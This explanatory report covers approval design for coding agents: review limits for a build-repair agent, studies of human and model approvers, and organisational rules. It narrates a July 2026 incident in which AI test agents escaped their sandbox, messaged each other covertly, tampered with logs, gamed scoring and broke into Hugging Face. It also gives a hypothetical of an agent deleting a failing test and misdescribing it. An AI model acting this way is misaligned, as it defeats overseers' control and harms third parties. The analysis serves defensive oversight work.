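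| What the repair changes | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary code or a package version | One maintainer |
| A test, if the repair removes, skips or weakens it | One maintainer, who records a reason |
| Login code, or a script that the build runs | Two maintainers |
| Build instructions, or more than 400 lines in total | Nobody; the program rejects it and an engineer takes over |

The agent has its own account, and the service counts approvals only from maintainers. Once a repair has enough approvals, the merge queue tests it on the latest main branch and merges it.

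The maintainers' time should also determine how many proposals the agent may open. If more arrive each day than the maintainers can review, the backlog grows by the difference. Two runs a night with three pull requests each produce at most six per repository, which take two hours to review at 20 minutes each. Across all 60 repositories, the agent could open 360 in a night, and reviewing them would take 120 hours. Under the shared limit of 20 suggested earlier, review would still take almost seven hours. If the maintainers can spare only four hours, the company should lower the limit to 12.

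The scheduler should also skip a repository that already has a repair waiting. Otherwise the build fails again the next night, and the agent proposes a second fix for the same fault. Research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that duplicates are among the most common reasons projects reject agents' pull requests.

Suppose the agent makes the build pass by deleting the failing test. The pull request is small, the remaining tests pass, and the agent describes the deleted test as outdated in its summary. The program that compares test counts finds 411 tests where there were 412, and flags the pull request as needing a recorded reason. The maintainer looks up what the test checked, finds that customers still depend on that behavior, and rejects the pull request, which leaves the build broken but keeps the bug out of the main branch.

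## Who should approve an action: a person, a model or a rule?

A pull request can wait until morning for review, but other actions take effect while the agent is still working. When the build-repair agent tries to run an unfamiliar script or download a package from a new address, an engineer, a second model or a rule written beforehand has to allow or block the action.

Any of them can make two kinds of mistake. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines a rate for each:

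miss rate = out-of-scope actions approved ÷ all out-of-scope actions

false-block rate = authorised actions blocked ÷ all authorised actions

An approver who refuses everything has a miss rate of zero and is useless, so neither figure means much without the other.

### An experiment with three kinds of approval

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three designs in an August 2026 study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each person supervised an assistant that attempted the same 18 actions during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven actions served the day's stated goals, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages nobody had asked it to open.

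The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model approved eight actions and passed the other ten to the participant. Each person in the third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, had none of these consequences and ran automatically.

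| | Approval of every action | Review by a model first | Users' standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than review by a model. The second difference is less certain because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 but did not save a statistically significant amount of time. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group.

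The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so 199 overreach actions came back to them during the day, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, bringing the total that went ahead in this group to 148.

The rules about private information show this most clearly. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". When the assistant then asked those 23 to let it read their private messages, 17 agreed.

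Yan can't explain why this group approved more. Part of the gap arises because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. But even when everyone is counted, 60% of the overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% when people approved every action.

The model never blocked anything. It flagged all seven overreach actions and passed them to participants, who approved almost half. If the software had refused everything the model flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three useful actions, including the $35 ride to the airport. The experiment therefore compares people's decisions in three settings, not a person's judgement with a model's.

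### What a simulated day can show

Before the study, Yan assigned every action to its category and ran the model once on each. All participants in a group therefore faced the same classifications, so errors by live software can't explain the differences between groups. A real product would have to classify actions as they arose. Yan built a classifier for this and tested it separately. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. Real "never" rules would therefore fail to stop more actions than those in the experiment.

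The simulation also had no real consequences, and people might guard their own bank records more carefully. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, because Yan counted anything outside the assigned task as overreach, even if the participant welcomed it. For example, calling the airport to confirm the flight counted as overreach, and 88% of the people who approved every action allowed the call.

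Yan recruited some extra people for the standing-rules group alone, which weakens the random assignment. Without them, the gap between that group and the people who approved every action was similar, at 25.0 points, but only 16 people remained in the standing-rules group. The larger limitation for a company is that participants saw at most 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes, which is too short to show how they would treat the hundredth prompt of a working week.

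### How people treat requests at work

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them when there are many. Discussions of it often cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic published the figure in its March 2026 account of auto mode without describing how it was measured. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97%.

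A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is more informative because it suggests that they look harder at a whole plan than at a single command.

Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

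That decline is good evidence of fatigue. The 13.6% is less reliable as an estimate for ordinary work, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and Anthropic was making a case for its own product. But the results show how little an inattentive second approver adds. Requiring approval from both the testers and the automatic reviewer would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the reviewer alone.

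Many developers who review an agent's code carefully still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The types included reading secrets, running destructive commands and changing production settings. Among the other developers the share was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

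Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy use could have led people both to hear of more problems and to approve more requests. Developers who inspected the changed lines of code approved several of the riskier types of action less often, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

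These are people's own descriptions of their habits, and approving a familiar, harmless command without reading it closely can be reasonable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller picture of which requests people check. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. But 77% checked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which are the riskier requests.

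Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, since people also approve requests because they are tired or in a hurry. A product that learns from past clicks could turn those approvals into a permanent permission. Refusals are ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests during a debugging session, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Someone who refuses a command may be rejecting only that command or the whole approach, and a simple "deny" button doesn't distinguish the two.

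*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including demonstrated attacks and flaws that had not yet caused harm. Failures of user approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action; some reports involved both. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Where the reports made clear whether the damage could be repaired, 40% of it was permanent.

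People report dramatic failures more readily than minor ones, so these proportions don't measure the risk of an ordinary run. Weaknesses in the harness contributed to 218 reports, so the proportions also don't justify blaming users for most of the damage. For example, a more attentive user would not have fixed a filter that blocked one deletion command and missed another.

### Fewer requests, with more information

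Even an attentive person can approve the wrong action if the approval request leaves out relevant facts. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but a planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's restriction.

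They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions between them. Each kind went to 20 people:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool and inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
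| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version showed the reviewer, for instance, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. The reviewer had to judge whether that was allowed. Most of the improvement came from supplying more facts. The further gain from organising them was uncertain once Hossain and colleagues accounted for differences between people and scenarios. They had not registered their analysis in advance, so the whole experiment needs repeating.

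Better prompts also take more effort. The organised version took twice as long as the short description, and participants rated it considerably more demanding. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests would occupy an engineer for almost two hours, while five would take less than three minutes. Informative prompts are therefore practical only if a company first gets rid of most of the requests.

An agent can also work on changes that a person can still discard. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user reviews them together, like a pull request for code. It interrupts the agent's work to ask the user only about sensitive accesses, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the file system as without it, and users had fewer interruptions. In 11 other tasks, commands had hidden harmful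 effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the file system held the changes in the other three for the user to reject. It can't hold back an email or a payment, so those still need approval first.

### How accurate automatic reviewers are

A model doesn't tire, but it does make mistakes, and developers have to balance blocking harmless actions against letting overreach through. Anthropic's reviewer starts with a quick check that deliberately errs toward blocking, then reconsiders whatever that check flags. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. But the second look also raised the share of real overreach that the reviewer missed from 6.6% to the 17% mentioned earlier. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere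 from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the full reviewer missed 5.7%.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 without review. Under manual approval, a person would have had to review the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask a person three times. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it does not guarantee security.

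An independent test of Anthropic's reviewer gave much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test, in which Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 variations on tasks such as cleaning up branches or cancelling a job. Many of the instructions were deliberately vague about which branches or jobs the user meant. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions. It doesn't send every action to the reviewer, so some of these were never checked, but the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did check.

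The approvers in the table below faced different actions under different conditions, so their results can't be used to rank them. Anthropic and OpenAI were also measuring their own products.

| Approver and test | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers, one dangerous command each | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Anthropic's automatic reviewer, same commands | 11.0% | Not reported |
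| Anthropic's automatic reviewer, real actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: OpenAI's reviewer | 9.7% of synthetic overreach | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| besthub.dev: Anthropic's auto mode, vague instructions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Yan: people approving every action | 40.3% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues: people with organised evidence | 24.2% | 14.2% |

The pattern makes sense if people and models are good at different things. A model can recognise a destructive command as easily on the fiftieth prompt as on the first. It does much worse when it has to guess what the user authorised, which the user usually knows. That explains why stating the scope helps (*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*). If the company tells the model that the task covers one repository and its repair branches, the model has less to guess.

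Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that people can't be replaced as approvers, because a prompt often omits what its author meant and no model can recover what is missing. They add that an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the reviewer. They found that 15 of 21 agent systems already in use asked users for approval while running, and that none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That count ends in April 2026 and is out of date, since Anthropic made its automatic reviewer the default on several plans in August. Their point about missing information still holds, but it supports having people define the task clearly rather than approve every command.

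### Rules that an organisation sets

The standing rules in Yan's experiment came from end users, who had to choose one answer for a broad category without knowing what the assistant would try. An organisation can instead have someone who understands the job write limits for particular resources. Such limits can give a definite answer that the person running the agent can't waive. Yan did not test limits of this kind, so the poor result for users' rules isn't evidence against them.

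The experiment illustrates why such limits have to be narrow. Its "never" rules always held, blocking 31 overreach actions but also 11 required ones. If a participant had chosen "never" for all four categories, the software would have stopped all seven overreach actions and six of the 11 useful ones. Narrower rules would have blocked fewer useful actions. For example, a rule that permitted one airport ride for up to $40 and refused other spending would have allowed the ride and still blocked both purchases that nobody had requested.

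Developers' own rules tend to allow too much. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules covered every command that starts Python, which can do nearly anything on the machine. Auto mode, in which a model reviews actions, ignores rules that broad. It also lets an organisation add "hard denies", which apply even if an employee asks for the action. But the model has to recognise a forbidden action before it can refuse it, so the organisation should also block forbidden destinations in the network.

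An organisation can also set its limits too tightly. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who switched off an agent's protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. People are less likely to turn off a control if they have an official way to request an exception, such as starting a new task with wider access.

As Yan proposes, repeated approvals can also suggest narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a single recipient. The policy's owner should decide whether to accept these rules, as with changes drawn from records of use.

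### Approvals for the nightly repair

Nobody is awake to answer the build-repair agent, so for this job "ask" has to mean "wait until morning". The company can settle most requests in advance and divide the rest between a model and its engineers:

| What the agent wants to do | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code, run the tests, push to a repair branch | A rule | The action goes ahead within the run's limits |
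| Merge, open another repository, contact an unlisted address | A rule | The software refuses |
| Run an unfamiliar script on the temporary machine | A model that knows the task's scope | The script runs, or the agent gets a reason and tries another way |
| Change the shared library | The library's maintainer, in the morning | The maintainer starts a new task or makes the change |
| Put a finished repair into the main branch | A maintainer of the repository | The merge queue tests it again |

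The model can't approve an action that a rule blocks, so its mistakes stay inside the one repository and the temporary machine. A person must approve actions that fail the undo test. Before approving a change to the shared library, the maintainer should see the original task, the exact change, the other projects that use the library, and whether the change is easy to reverse.

The company can also test its own approvers by occasionally putting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request among real requests, as Anthropic's vendor did, and counting how often people approve it. It could give the model the same requests. If the maintainers approve most of the imitations, the company should reduce the number of requests they receive before it asks them to read more carefully.

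## Do the limits hold against very capable agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the production systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face, without being told to do either. Both companies have published detailed accounts, and outside researchers have read many of the agents' transcripts, so the case shows unusually clearly how limits can fail against capable agents.

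### From a test to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes without direct internet access and intended each agent to work separately. The agents could install software packages through an internal service that fetched them from outside, much as the build-repair agent uses its package mirror.

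The trouble had started two months earlier in other work. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 8 May received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get them through the package service, but found that it could store a file there. Within days, agents were leaving notes for each other there, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the people in charge of incident response did not understand its significance.

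On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were exchanging messages through the package service, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The run continued until 4 July, when the agents' traffic overloaded the service. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had taken over the service. It rebuilt the service and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

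By 8 July the agents had regained internet access through a different flaw. Two days later, one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run their own code on 41 production servers, gain administrator-level access to parts of the company's computing clusters, and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were.

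OpenAI didn't know either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity around the package service led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found during the investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the break-in, and OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

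The damage could have been much worse. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the tests. Hugging Face believed that the agents attacked to steal the solutions. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, the agents could already produce the expected answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could make those answers look honestly earned. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's scoring didn't include the check they were trying to get past.

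### What happened to the five controls

METR examined the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's safeguards, so the evidence on the controls comes mostly from the two companies:

| Control | State during the incident | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Access list | Incomplete: the agents had no direct internet access, but the package service did | OpenAI removed the package service from this environment and now restricts connections at two separate layers |
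| Limits on money, actions and time | Weak: OpenAI allowed some very long runs to measure the models' full abilities | OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations across the company |
| Independent records and alarms | Present but not acted on in June; monitoring of the agents' reasoning did not cover these runs | OpenAI extended that monitoring; both companies now page staff at any hour about severe alerts |
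| Withheld credentials | Weak: OpenAI's agents shared a credential, and one Hugging Face account had far too much access | OpenAI removed the shared credential; Hugging Face replaced the affected ones |
| Review by someone else | Missing: OpenAI had not applied its automatic reviewer to these runs | OpenAI is defining who can stop a run and who must approve a restart |

The alarms are the clearest example of a control that worked but achieved little. Even on 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's clusters. At Hugging Face, several security tools detected signs of the attack, but nothing combined those signs or raised their priority while the attack was under way, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the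 intrusion*. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful ones.

On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new rule under which staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Agents this fast can still do a lot in half an hour, so OpenAI is also working towards automatic shutdown.

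OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI knew about this incident when it improved the monitoring, so the estimate doesn't show how well the monitoring would detect an unfamiliar one.

Time limits ended an agent's run but not the project, because the agent's messages and tools stayed in the package service for other agents to use. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator rights. A limit on each run therefore does little unless the company also clears out whatever the run has left in shared systems.

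One of the agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and waited. When another agent posted "GO", the first treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. Requiring a second approval gives no protection if the approver is another agent pursuing the same goal.

The incident also supports keeping records where the agent can't alter them. METR found that agents had altered the recorded results of some commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The alterations it noticed were small tests, but more careful alterations would have been harder to find. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two findings may concern different runs or different logs, but the published accounts are unclear about which.

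### Barriers that fail together

OpenAI concludes that organisations need several overlapping controls that are independent of one another. Independence matters at least as much as the number of controls. Suppose a sandbox fails to hold an agent 1 time in 100, and a firewall around it also fails 1 time in 100. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(sandbox fails) × P(firewall fails, given that the sandbox has failed)

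If the failures are independent, the firewall is no more likely to fail when the sandbox has failed. The chance that both fail is then 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that both barriers depend on one service, and that a failure of this service, which happens 1 time in 200, defeats them both. Each barrier still fails 1 time in 100 overall, so a test of either one alone would show no difference. For that to be true, each must fail 1 time in 199 when the shared service is sound. The chance that both fail is then

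1/200 + 199/200 × (1/199)² = 1/199

The agent now gets past both barriers about 50 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests, almost always because of the shared service.

OpenAI's package service was a shared weakness of this kind, because two forms of isolation failed through it. Agents could use it to reach the internet and to communicate with other agents that were supposed to be separate. All of them had the same credential for the service, which helped some of them become administrators. The secrets that agents read on 19 July also included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The tool had already raised its alarm, but an agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with a later alarm.

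A shared credential can do the same damage. Hugging Face divided its work among several clusters, which should have confined a break-in to one of them. noze explains that one account had mistakenly received full administrator rights, and its stolen credential gave access to several clusters.

The calculation also treats failures as accidents, but an agent may be looking for them. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both barriers, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is

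1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these tests, and one agent's discovery could soon help hundreds of others. In practice, attempts also aren't independent, because a flaw can be used until someone fixes it.

A second barrier is most useful if the run stops when the first one fails. On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent kept working and found a way through the package service. If the blocked connection had ended the run, the firewall would have had to hold only once. To contain the other agents as well, OpenAI would have had to pause the whole evaluation.

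### Better agents or better limits?

Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* summarises the company as concluding that the failure was one of alignment as much as security. That wording is CyberScoop's, but OpenAI names both the agents' behaviour and the missing safeguards as causes.

Limits alone arguably could not have solved this problem. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and it repaired the package service after the outage, but the agents were back on the internet within two days. Between 26 June and 13 July they exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in that service. A company can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about, so at some point it depends on the agent not looking for flaws, or not using the ones it finds.

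The agents' reasoning supports this argument, because many recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% quickly joined in. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". OpenAI found that training had probably encouraged the others. Some training tasks had rewarded agents for answers they got by probing the systems around them, and the agents probed more often as training went on.

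In its own preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with a commercial product's system prompt and harness, the software surrounding the model. This improvement came without retraining the model. It is large, but a hundredth of 700 agents would still be seven, and in July a single agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds more.

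The opposing argument is that the limits were badly incomplete, so their failure is weak evidence about what good limits could do. noze, which offers support to companies under attack, argues that the decisive weaknesses at Hugging Face were ordinary: an account with too many rights, a signing key stored where a compromised program could read it, and a valid network login left in the wrong place. Separate credentials with narrower permissions would have made each less useful to the agents.

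OpenAI's chronology supports the same argument. If staff had paused ExploitGym on 27 June until they understood the messages between agents, the runs that attacked Hugging Face would not have started when they did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this as one of several missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

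There is strong evidence that ordinary measures would have reduced the harm, because so much of the harm depended on ignored warnings and excessive access. The evidence that those measures would have contained the agents is weaker, because the agents never faced an environment with separate credentials, no shared service and an automatic stop. Nobody knows how long such an environment would have contained them.

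The two arguments concern different parts of the same risk:

chance of a breach = chance that an agent tries × chance that the limits fail if it does

The chance that an agent gets past its limits is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that the limits fail when it does. Halving either one halves the result. But a model that is better at finding flaws makes the limits more likely to fail, so limits that were adequate for one model may not be for its successor. As capability rises, the company has to strengthen the limits or have better grounds for believing that the agent won't try to get past them.

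OpenAI can work on both limits and alignment because it trains the models. A company that rents a model can't retrain it. It can choose the model, the harness and the instructions, but it depends largely on the developer and outside testers for evidence about how the model behaves. Its own effort is therefore usually more useful when it goes into limits, even if alignment matters just as much.

### What carries over to ordinary work

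The incident doesn't provide a failure rate for ordinary agents. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, and OpenAI had deliberately left out safeguards that its customers' agents have. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and whose training had made it unusually persistent. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Axios reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into real systems, but those cases happened during testing before release too.

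Some of the conditions are nevertheless common. The behaviour first appeared in May, when agents doing tasks unrelated to hacking couldn't reach a file they needed. Those agents were also research models in training, but ordinary agents often find that a file is missing or a service is down. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, also took part in the July attack, though in a smaller role and without its usual safeguards. Hugging Face's systems were not a test environment. Any company could have a similar account with too many permissions, or alarms that nobody connects, and outside agents could find these weaknesses even if the company's own agents never misbehave.

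The earlier plan limits the build-repair agent to downloads from the package mirror, but METR notes that in July the minimal permissions needed to install packages were enough for agents to leave messages. If agents in all 60 repositories used one mirror, a flaw in it could connect them to each other as well as to the internet. This strengthens the case for closing the connection to the mirror before the agent starts work.

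The company should also check what its other barriers have in common. Three proxies offer little more protection than one if they run on the same machine or share an administrator's password. The alarms need a different administrator account from the proxies, and the engineer on call needs to be able to shut down the test machine without going through any system the agent can reach.

The alarm rule needs to be stricter too. Under the earlier plan, software stops a run if nobody acknowledges an urgent alarm within 15 minutes. This rule would not have helped on 27 June, when staff responded to the alert, investigated it and let the run continue. An urgent alarm should stop the run at once and keep the scheduler paused until an engineer has recorded the cause and a second person has approved the restart. The company would then lose one night's repair to a false alarm.

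Finally, the agent needs an acceptable way to give up. Some builds fail because an outside service is down, and no change to the repository will fix them. The instructions should say that a report explaining why the build can't be repaired is a good result, and the harness should end the run when it receives one. This gives the agent less reason to test the limits, although it doesn't enforce anything.
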